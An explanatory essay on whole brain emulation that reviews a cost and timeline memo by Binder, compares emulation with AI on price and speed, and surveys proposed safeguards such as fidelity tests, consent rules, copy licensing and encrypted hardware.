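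The update rules are the least certain part of the schedule. An experimenter stimulates a neuron, waits, then kills it to see what has changed, so each measurement captures a single moment. Binder estimates that each measurement would cost $30 to $100. A million would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. He doesn't know how many the project would need, and says nobody has tried to learn the full update rules of even one type of neuron. A million would allow at least a thousand for each of the brain's several hundred types, which might be enough if each type follows its own rules, but would be too few if the rules depend on which other cells are nearby. A detailed molecular simulation could record a neuron's whole history instead of one moment, but each run would currently cost $20,000 to $2 million.

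### Twenty thousand chips for one person

Binder's estimate of the computing power needed to run an emulation starts from a fairly detailed brain model in the 2025 report. A simple program for this model would update all 170 trillion connections 10,000 times a second. The arithmetic alone would take about 200,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that became standard for AI work in 2023. Moving data in and out of memory could raise the number to a million. But neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second, so nearly all of these updates would process no impulse. Binder estimates that updating a connection only when an impulse reaches it would make the whole simulation 10 to 50 times faster.

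Memory then becomes the limit, because the program has to store the strength, destination and recent history of each connection even when the connection is idle. The number of chips is

chips = connections × bytes per connection / memory per chip

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. The table works backwards from the total memory in each of Binder's cases. Its prices are for his rounded number of chips, at $2 an hour per chip.

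| Case | Bytes per connection | Total memory | Chips by the formula | Chips in the memo | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 21 | 3.5 million GB | 44,000 | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| Central | 12 | 2 million GB | 25,000 | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Optimistic | 6 | 1 million GB | 12,500 | 10,000 | $20,000 |

The arithmetic is sound apart from some generous rounding, but the bytes per connection are uncertain. The central and optimistic cases get their low averages by deleting many of the weakest connections, and nobody has shown that a detailed brain simulation would still work without them. The pessimistic case may also be too low. According to Claude's appendix, the data needed for learning might require greater precision, which would raise the total to about 56,000 chips. But newer chips have more memory. The H200 holds 141 gigabytes, so the central case would need only about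 14,000 of them.

Machine Heart's *Can We Outsmart AI by Uploading Our Minds?* reports that Isaak Freeman, who favours emulation, gives a similar estimate of tens of thousands of H100s. Freeman co-wrote the 2025 report that Binder relies on, so their agreement only weakly confirms the estimate.

### The limit on speed

Binder expects early emulations to run at no more than about five times human speed. The emulation advances in steps of 100 microseconds of simulated time, and all the chips have to finish one step before starting the next. With 20,000 chips, each simulates about 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to calculate a step. At five times human speed, the chips have 20 microseconds per step, which leaves about nine for exchanging signals. At ten times human speed, they have only ten microseconds, less than the calculations take.

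This limit depends on the number of chips as well as on physics. With 40,000 chips, each would simulate half as many neurons, and the emulation might reach ten times human speed at twice the hourly cost. Chips that simulate distant parts of the brain may also not need to exchange signals at every step, because a real impulse takes a millisecond or more to travel that far. So an early emulation might run at 10 or 20 times human speed if somebody paid for it.

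A hundred times human speed would be much harder, since each step would have to finish in one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and return. The thousandfold speed in Salamon's examples would allow a tenth of a microsecond per step, in which light travels 30 metres. Reaching that speed would require a different kind of machine or a much simpler model of the brain.

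### Could an emulation compete with AI?

An hour of computing would cost $40,000 and produce one to five hours of an emulated person's work, so each hour of work would cost $8,000 to $40,000. Binder compares this with $200 an hour for a senior professional, which makes the emulation 40 to 200 times as expensive. AI would be much cheaper than either. He estimates that a leading AI model can write a 2,000-word document for a few cents, and that the chips needed for one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of such a model at once.

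The world's stock of AI chips also limits the number of emulations. Binder uses a forecast of 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, which would run 5,000 emulations if they used every chip and 50 if they used 1%. A million emulated soldiers would need 200 times that stock.

At these prices, nobody would borrow money to copy an emulated lawyer. The fall in wages that Hanson describes and Shulman's superorganisms both depend on emulations costing less than human workers. Working only at peak performance might make a superorganism several times as productive, but it would need to be at least 40 times as productive to compete with human professionals. Wages might still collapse, but because of AI. Some of the pressures that Shulman describes already apply to AI models. A company trains a model once, runs as many copies as customers will pay for, and ends each one when its task is done.

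However, the memo's prices are for present hardware, and Schons doesn't expect a human emulation before the late 2040s. If the computing and memory that a dollar buys doubled every two years, emulations would be about a thousand times cheaper after 20 years. A person-hour would then cost $8 to $40, less than many professionals earn now. The fears about wages could therefore become serious again if both emulation and AGI arrived around 2050, but they are much weaker if emulation arrives in the next decade with AGI's help.

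Distilling the emulation into a smaller network could reduce the cost sooner. Binder cites Joe Carlsmith's estimate that about 10¹⁵ operations a second might be enough to match the brain's cognitive work. By Binder's figures for an H100, eight chips could do that for about $16 an hour. But nobody knows whether a network that small could reproduce a particular person, especially over months. A cheap copy might therefore be good enough for answering questions but not for a job that depends on long-term judgement.

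Even a perfect distilled copy would have to compete with AI designed for the job. Binder expects it to lose, because the brain had to be made of living tissue and much of it handles tasks that office work doesn't need, such as controlling a body. He also thinks it unlikely that AI progress would stop at just the level that makes emulation possible. This argument seems strong for most jobs, but it hardly applies to those in which the customer wants a particular person. For example, a family might pay to talk to a copy of a dead parent, and a dictator might want advisers copied from his brother.

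Binder also rejects the idea of studying an emulation as a working example of human values. He argues that language models have already learned a great deal about those values from human writing, and that researchers can interview living people without killing them. If neuroscience reveals how the brain forms values, he expects it to do so long before anyone completes an emulation.

### What would early funding buy?

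Binder thinks emulation could matter most if governments agreed to stop developing more advanced AI and used the time to build emulations. For most AGI dates he considers, he guesses that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would make emulations available about 0.3 months earlier. The money would make a difference only if the agreement collapsed during those few days, when emulations would be available with the extra funding but not without it.

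Let h be the chance that the ban collapses in any month, T the number of months needed to build emulations, and Δ the number of months saved. The chance that the ban collapses in that interval is about

V = Δ × h × e^(−hT)

The factor e^(−hT) is the chance that the ban survives long enough for emulations to be ready. With Δ = 0.3 and T = 12, the results are:

| Average length of ban | Chance that it lasts 12 months | Chance that the saved time matters |
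|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1 year | 37% | 0.9% |
| 3 years | 72% | 0.6% |
| 10 years | 90% | 0.2% |

A weak ban would usually collapse before emulations were ready with or without the extra money, while a strong one would usually last long enough either way. The money helps most when the average ban lasts as long as the project, which means h = 1/12. The chance is then

0.3 / (2.718 × 12) = 0.0092

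or about 0.9%. Because the real rate of collapse is unlikely to be so convenient, Binder uses 0.3%. He multiplies this by a 10% chance that emulations are useful at all, a 10% chance that politics permits a ban, and a reduction of ten percentage points in the risk of catastrophe if emulations arrive in time. The result is

0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000003

or three in a million for $100 million. Binder concludes that the investment is probably not cost-effective, though $10 million might be. His standard is high, because he is comparing it with other ways to prevent a global catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive today, three in a million amounts to 24,000 expected lives at about $4,000 each. That is in the same range as the most effective health charities, but every factor in the calculation is a guess.

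The 0.3 months is the most doubtful of these guesses. Binder assumes that if AGI is ten years away, the whole field's work until then would save only two months afterwards, because AGI would redo most of it quickly. But working out the update rules before AGI arrives could save most of the 3 to 12 months he allows for that step.

The 12-month build also depends on AGI already existing when the ban begins. If governments stopped AI before that, researchers would have to build emulations without AGI's help, which might take 25 years. If a billion dollars shortened this by five years, the saved time would have about a 7% chance of mattering at the best-case rate of collapse (5 / (2.718 × 25)). In Binder's own version, a billion dollars saves half a month, which gives about 1.5%. Early funding for emulation therefore looks best to someone who expects a long ban that starts before AGI.

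### Those who still favour emulation

Commenters on the memo raised few objections. One of them, Seth Herd, agreed that emulation is unlikely to help with the risks of AGI and is a bad investment. The disagreement comes from people who had elsewhere proposed emulation as a safety measure.

*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a LessWrong dialogue, examines a plan by David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as davidad, to emulate people who work on AI alignment and run them faster than real time. He hopes they would be easier to trust than a language model. The participants, who included Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Sandberg, discussed whether barcoding is the main obstacle. In barcoding, a virus gives each neuron its own genetic label so that researchers can trace connections by reading DNA instead of photographing slices. Binder objects that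 the virus would have to label 86 billion neurons in a living brain, and that nobody has yet used the method to map every connection in a whole brain.

The plan also depends heavily on speed. A hundred emulated researchers at five times human speed would do the work of 500 people, but they would need two million chips and cost $4 million an hour. For the same money, a project could hire 20,000 senior professionals at $200 an hour. The emulations would be worth the money only if each could do something that those professionals could not do with AI's help.

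According to Machine Heart, Freeman argues that biological humans can't keep up with AI and that uploading is the only viable way for people to remain relevant. He thinks a human simulation might be possible within a decade, though the article also describes the work as a multi-decade effort costing billions. Binder's comparison of costs also counts against the hope that uploading would keep people relevant. It might keep them alive longer, but an emulated person running a few times faster than a living one would still fall behind AI that kept improving.

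*Digital people could make AI safer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concedes that emulation has only a small chance of coming first. It argues that the research might help before anyone completes an emulation, for example by producing fast connections between brains and computers that could help people align AI. Steven Byrnes makes a similar case for mapping the brain's wiring, which he wants to use to study human drives. Binder's objections about timing and running costs don't apply to these benefits, since neither requires an emulated person. But researchers who want better implants or a map of the hypothalamus could pursue them without trying to emulate a whole brain.

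Some people also hope to avoid much of the scanning that takes up most of Binder's schedule. Researchers could train neural networks on recordings from many people's brains, then scan only the regions that make one person different from another. But machine learning would have to fill very large gaps, and the resulting emulation might behave like the person in conversation without sharing their motives.

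### Emulations built by AI

If AGI arrives first and remains under human control, someone may still use it to build emulations. Employers would have little reason to pay for them, but dying patients, rich people who want to live longer and ageing rulers might. Binder doubts that even a superintelligence would find a fundamentally better way to scan a brain. It would still have to capture details 15 nanometres wide, which amounts to millions of gigabytes of data, and no known signal can carry that much out of a living brain without damaging it. He says he hasn't investigated exotic possibilities such as microscopic robots, so his estimate of about a year could be too long. It could also be too short if the biology proves harder than he expects.

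Fears about wages and leaks to AI developers would matter much less by then, but other dangers would return quickly. If computing power were the last obstacle, a human emulation might follow a mouse emulation by about 20 years. In Binder's schedule, the gap is a few months, and legislators would have only that long to decide who owns a dead person's house, whether copies can vote, and what a company owes to an emulation it has damaged.

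The number of emulations could also rise suddenly, because AI companies would already own the chips to run them. With 100 million H100-equivalents, the world could run about 5,000 emulations at 20,000 chips each. If AI then learned to distil a person into a program that runs on eight chips, a software update could let the same hardware run more than 12 million. If those copies were in distress and nobody noticed for a day, they would experience about 34,000 years of suffering between them.

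Testing would be hard to speed up by the same amount. Even if a very capable AI designs the test, a two-month comparison with living mice can't reveal a fault that takes six months to appear. A careful project would wait, but a patient with three months to live might beg it not to, and the AI might estimate that the emulation would probably be fine. The patient could then wake as an emulation with slightly wrong update rules and become someone else over the following year.

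A ruler might also use AI to have himself emulated, so that he would never need a successor. An old ruler who expected to die soon would have less reason to fear the scan, and with AGI he might have to wait only a year or two for the technology.

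## What has been proposed to reduce these risks?

Most proposals for making emulation safer are only sketches, and they differ in how early someone would have to act on them. If the first human emulation came only a few months after an AI-built mouse emulation, rules written in between would be too late to change how laboratories did their research or whom they scanned.

### During research

Laboratories already have to decide whether to publish their methods, and Eckersley and Sandberg think the right choice depends on computer security. In their view, open methods would make the technology safer if the computers that run emulations can be kept secure, but may make it more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They tentatively expect that the computers can be secured, so they recommend open science and free software. Openness would probably make it harder for any single project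 to gain a decisive lead and let outsiders find faults in the code before anyone used it to run a person. But once a working emulator is free to download, anyone who steals a scan needs only a computer to run it.

Insecure computers also weaken the case for secrecy. A laboratory that can't protect its machines can't protect its code, so foreign intelligence services would get the software, while secrecy would keep it from researchers who might have fixed it. Secrecy would still stop less skilled thieves, which might delay the software's spread by a few years.

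AI developers are a separate problem, because they could use a published learning rule without breaking into a laboratory's systems. A laboratory could publish its tests and simulation software but withhold what it discovers about learning rules. It should withhold people's scans in any case, since it can publish code without them. Wong (2024), in *Why Whole Brain Emulation isn't a threat to humanity*, expects early emulation to be open source and closely watched by experts. Nothing obliges companies to work that way, and Eon has not published enough about its simulated fly for outsiders to determine how it works.

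Committees that license animal experiments could apply Sandberg's principle of analogy to animal emulations if the law let them. The European Union's directive on animal research covers live vertebrates and live cephalopods, such as octopuses, so it seems not to protect an emulated mouse. Legislators could extend it, but inspectors would then have to examine computer logs instead of cages. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger took a stricter view. According to Gizmodo, he argued in 2003 that developing software capable of suffering would be deeply unethical, and compared it to engineering infants with mental disabilities for research. A ban based on that principle would stop emulation long before it reached humans, but only in countries that adopted it.

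Funders can influence which parts of the research advance first. Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to use small animals to find out which biological details an emulation needs. They suggest that focused research organizations, which are teams set up to complete one large technical project, may suit this work better than ordinary laboratories if they have reliable long-term funding. Such funding would reduce the pressure to hurry, but it would not stop a rival with impatient investors from rushing. Critics who think partial results endanger everyone would prefer funders to pay for none of this work, although some make an exception for maps of the brain's wiring.

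Both sides should find it easier to support better tests, because these reveal little about how a brain learns. In its December newsletter, Carboncopies (2025) describes a Brain Emulation Challenge it is preparing. The challenge's software grows artificial neural tissue, trains a hidden function into it, and generates the images and recordings that a laboratory would get from real tissue. Contestants try to rebuild the network from these data. The organizers know what the original does, so they can score each attempt. Carboncopies acknowledges that a method may succeed on artificial tissue and still fail on a real brain.

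Carboncopies and the Brain Preservation Foundation run a contest with a $100,000 prize for the first person to read a non-trivial memory from a static map of connections. A project could use such a method to check a human scan for a known memory without running an emulation. But anyone who got hold of a preserved brain could search it in the same way.

### Before the first human scan

The main proposal for preventing damaged emulations and value drift is for a regulator to forbid human emulation until a project passes agreed tests of fidelity, meaning how closely an emulation matches the original person. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) calls for legal and ethical standards that recommend a minimum set of standardized tests. Some would examine the network, for example by checking whether neurons fire together as often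 as they should, since a simulation that uses overly long time steps can produce false synchrony. Others would test memory, language, movement, planning and social understanding, along with the person's own memories and professional skills. The emulation should match the person rather than score highly, so an emulation of a man with dyslexia should also have dyslexia.

A regulator would find it hard to set the pass mark. Suppose there are 100 independent tests, each with a threshold that the original person would fail 5% of the time if retested on another day. The chance that a perfect emulation passes them all is

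0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

or 0.6%. Allowing ten failures would let about 99% of perfect emulations pass, but an emulation could then fail all ten tests of compassion and still qualify. The regulator would have to make some tests compulsory and repeat them to reduce the effect of chance.

It is also hard to decide when to test an emulation. Linssen and Koene expect that becoming an emulation would change someone's personality and goals, so they suggest a first round of tests immediately afterwards. But errors in the update rules may not appear for months, and by then they would be hard to distinguish from ordinary reactions to a strange new life. A project could run a second version with finer time steps and greater numerical precision to see whether the two diverge. That would reveal errors in the simulation, but not a biological process missing from both versions.

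Engineers might also adjust an emulation until it passed, which would make the tests much less informative. Keeping some tests secret, as in the Brain Emulation Challenge, would help. Linssen and Koene call even a comprehensive set of tests necessary but not sufficient. Testing human emulations also means creating some that fail, and Koene (2025), in *From Structure to Self*, lists discarding imperfect emulations among the ethical problems the field has to face.

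Competing hosts might offer emulation at several levels of quality, and Linssen and Koene worry that people who couldn't afford the best would live with mental impairments. They suggest that a legal minimum for fidelity, backups and protection against viruses could work like a human right, and that hosts should be liable for damage caused by running someone in too little detail. A minimum would keep hosts from selling cheap, damaging emulations, but poor people would have no emulation unless somebody subsidized the ones that met it.

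Consent rules would address mistreatment. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026), which concerns software models of living people's minds, recommends that people consent to each use separately and be able to revoke their consent. A person might let a model draft messages but not send them, or let it support medical treatment but not inform an insurer. A brain donor could likewise consent separately to the scan and to having the emulation run, copied, edited or sold. But after the scan, only the emulation could revoke consent, so the law would have to let it overrule the donor's instructions.

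It would also have to specify what a donor can agree to on behalf of copies. According to *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies and brains, some supporters of emulation think each copy immediately becomes a distinct person, and that ending a copy is therefore a death. On that view, no donor could consent to it on the copy's behalf. One respondent noted that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about emulation would, by definition, still be enthusiastic, so its satisfaction would be poor evidence that the donor had survived.

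Existing law might restrict who could volunteer. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* reports that Sandberg compared destructive scanning to assisted suicide with unknown odds. Oregon, for example, permits assisted dying only for patients expected to die within six months. If scanning came under similar rules, the first emulations would be of dying people, whether or not they were suited to life as an emulation.

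That would thwart the proposal Shulman thought might do the most good, which is to shape the character of the first emulations through "careful selection, testing, and cultivation". A project, or the government supervising it, would choose benevolent people to emulate and develop that benevolence in their copies before competition or conquest decided whose descendants would dominate.

A project choosing people to emulate should look for concern that extends to strangers, because even a selfish person would have reason to make her copies loyal to one another. Shulman points out that someone who cared only about her own future selves would still want them to care about each other. If she cares equally about two copies, she is most likely to get what she wants when each also values the other.

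Scanning several unrelated people would provide some protection against a bad choice. If each candidate had a 10% chance of a serious hidden flaw, copying only one person would leave a 10% chance that every emulation had it. With five people, the chance that all were flawed would be one in 100,000, but the chance that at least one was would rise to 41%. Diversity therefore helps only if a flawed person's copies can't crowd out the rest. Those choosing whom to scan must also want benevolent people, and a government seeking soldiers or a firm seeking cheap workers may not.

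### Once copies are running

Limits on copying could keep one lineage from crowding out others and slow the fall in wages. A government might license each running copy and require data centres to report them. But a limit on the number of copies would do little if owners could run them faster, since one emulation at ten times human speed does roughly the work of ten. A sensible licence would limit the number of copies multiplied by their speed.

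Enforcement would be easiest early on. If one emulation needs about 20,000 advanced chips, the central estimate discussed earlier, inspectors would only have to watch large data centres. They would have to watch nearly every office with a rack of servers if engineers later reduced that to eight chips.

A limit in one country may also fail if customers can send their work to cheaper copies abroad, because the country then loses the work, the tax revenue and the higher wage it hoped to protect. Each government has an incentive to drop its limit, because it would do better by doing so if others kept theirs, and keeping its own would be useless if they didn't. Governments could ban imports of cheap emulated work, but a ban might be hard to enforce because a contract drafted by an emulation looks like any other.

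International agreement could solve this only if it exposed cheating quickly. If a cheating country's emulated workforce doubles every d months and inspectors visit every t months, the workforce can grow between visits by a factor of

2^(t/d)

Cheating that doubled in scale every month could grow 4,096-fold between yearly inspections, but only about 17% between weekly ones. In practice, a shortage of chips would slow cheating, so inspectors might do better to track chip factories and deliveries. Shulman's inspection teams of copies could watch sites continuously if countries trusted the hardware running the copies. The treaty would still fail if a country that could make its own advanced chips refused to join.

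Legal personhood addresses a different danger, that an emulation would have no rights against whoever held its file. Harsimony (2026), in *Personhood for digital minds is good*, proposes giving digital minds, including emulations, market rights and legal liability, but leaving voting rights for later. Companies already have a similar status, and a legislature could grant it to digital minds without first deciding whether they feel anything. An emulation with these rights could own its labour and sue someone who stole its wages.

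Copying makes liability easy to evade. An emulation could create a copy with no money, let it commit a fraud, and keep the proceeds after the copy had ended. Courts sometimes hold a parent company liable for its shell companies, and a similar rule could make emulations liable for the copies they create. Market rights also wouldn't protect an emulation whose wages no longer covered its rent. Linssen and Koene suggest that emulated people should own the hardware they run on, as we own our bodies. At 20,000 chips and, say, $25,000 a chip, that hardware would cost $500 million. Requiring every new copy to own its hardware outright would also severely limit copying.

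In *A Computational Systems Framework for AI-Mediated Identity and Human Continuity*, Tirkey (2026) proposes extending legal protection of human identity beyond biological life, with principles that include human dignity and consent to future uses. This suits an emulation better than company law does, because it starts with the person who was scanned. But two copies are equally continuous with that person, so continuity alone can't determine which copy owns that person's house.

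Protected hardware might stop thieves and hosts from reading or copying an emulation. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015), Eckersley said that engineers could build fully encrypted computers, but that nobody did because they were less convenient. Cloud companies generally decrypted data to process it. Some newer AI chips decrypt data only inside the processor, which helps, but data centre operators can physically tamper with the chips.

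A stronger method, homomorphic encryption, lets a computer work on data it never decrypts. Dragonsphere Report's *Pre-Investigation into Security Requirements for Future Brain Emulations* (2021), a newsletter by a self-described beginner, quotes a programmer's example in which a computer adds encrypted versions of 4 and 5, and the result decrypts to 9. The programmer warned that the method is either very slow or restricted to certain kinds of calculation. If it made an emulation a thousand times slower, the emulation would need 20 million chips instead of 20,000 to run in real time, assuming the work could be divided among them.

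The newsletter also mentions chips with a physical signature that nobody can duplicate. An emulation tied to one such chip would be hard to steal, but its backups would be useless if the chip failed. To prevent that, someone would need the power to move the emulation to new hardware, and a thief or corrupt official could abuse that power.

Encryption could also conceal cruelty. A welfare inspector would need to know whether an emulation was in pain, but the data that reveal pain might also reveal its thoughts and memories. One compromise would be a small program inside the protected hardware whose only output is an alarm when distress lasts too long. Inspectors would have to check that the program recognized distress in that particular mind, and that the host hadn't trained the emulation to hide it.

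### What existing law covers

No law or official guidance from 2025 or 2026 appears to deal specifically with whole brain emulation, and there appears to be no public programme to emulate a human brain. The nearest rules concern devices and data from living people. UNESCO's 194 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025, but it doesn't bind governments. *Safeguarding human agency in the age of neurotechnology* (Curtis) describes the Recommendation's principles of mental privacy, cognitive liberty and human oversight, which would suit emulations well. *Governing neuro-AI*, a September 2026 statement by the Ethics Advice Mechanism for the European Commission, addresses systems that use AI to monitor or influence the brain.

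UOC's *The EU's AI Act could indirectly regulate emerging neurotechnologies* (2026) reports a legal researcher's finding that the Act was not designed for such technologies. If a court counted an emulation as an AI system, the Act might protect people from the emulation but would give it no rights. In 2024, Utah barred state bodies from recognizing AI as a legal person, so an emulation there might have to prove that it isn't AI before it could be recognized as one.

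In many places, a brain scan made after death for emulation could have less privacy protection than data from a headset that tracks attention, even though the scan would be a far more complete record of the person. Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut passed similar laws in 2025. But California's law covers information from measuring the activity of someone's nervous system, and a wiring map made after death may not count because it records structure. The European Union's data protection regulation doesn't apply to the dead, although member states can make their own rules.

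Public money funds related work. *The AI revolution reaching inside the brain*, an article in the European Commission's Horizon Magazine, describes Viktor Jirsa's effort in Marseille to let surgeons test operations on a computer model of a patient's brain. These models, called digital twins, don't reproduce the patient's mind.

### What helps if AI comes first

Closing the gap in neural-data law would be useful whether emulation or advanced AI came first, because it would protect people whose brains are already in storage and courts could enforce it before any emulation exists. Secure hardware would protect any valuable software, including AI models, and rules on liability and on counting copies would apply to other digital minds too. Fidelity tests also need to be ready early in either case, because if AI built the emulations, there would be little time to agree on a pass mark.

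Other measures would help mainly if emulation comes before AGI. Choosing the first people to be emulated carefully would always matter to them and to those around them, but it could shape the arrival of AGI only if their copies existed in time to build or supervise it. Licensing copies to protect wages would achieve little once AI did the same work for less, although licences might still be needed to prevent mass suffering or keep elections fair. Open methods would still let outsiders check the software for faults, but they could do little about a decisive lead that an AI company already had.
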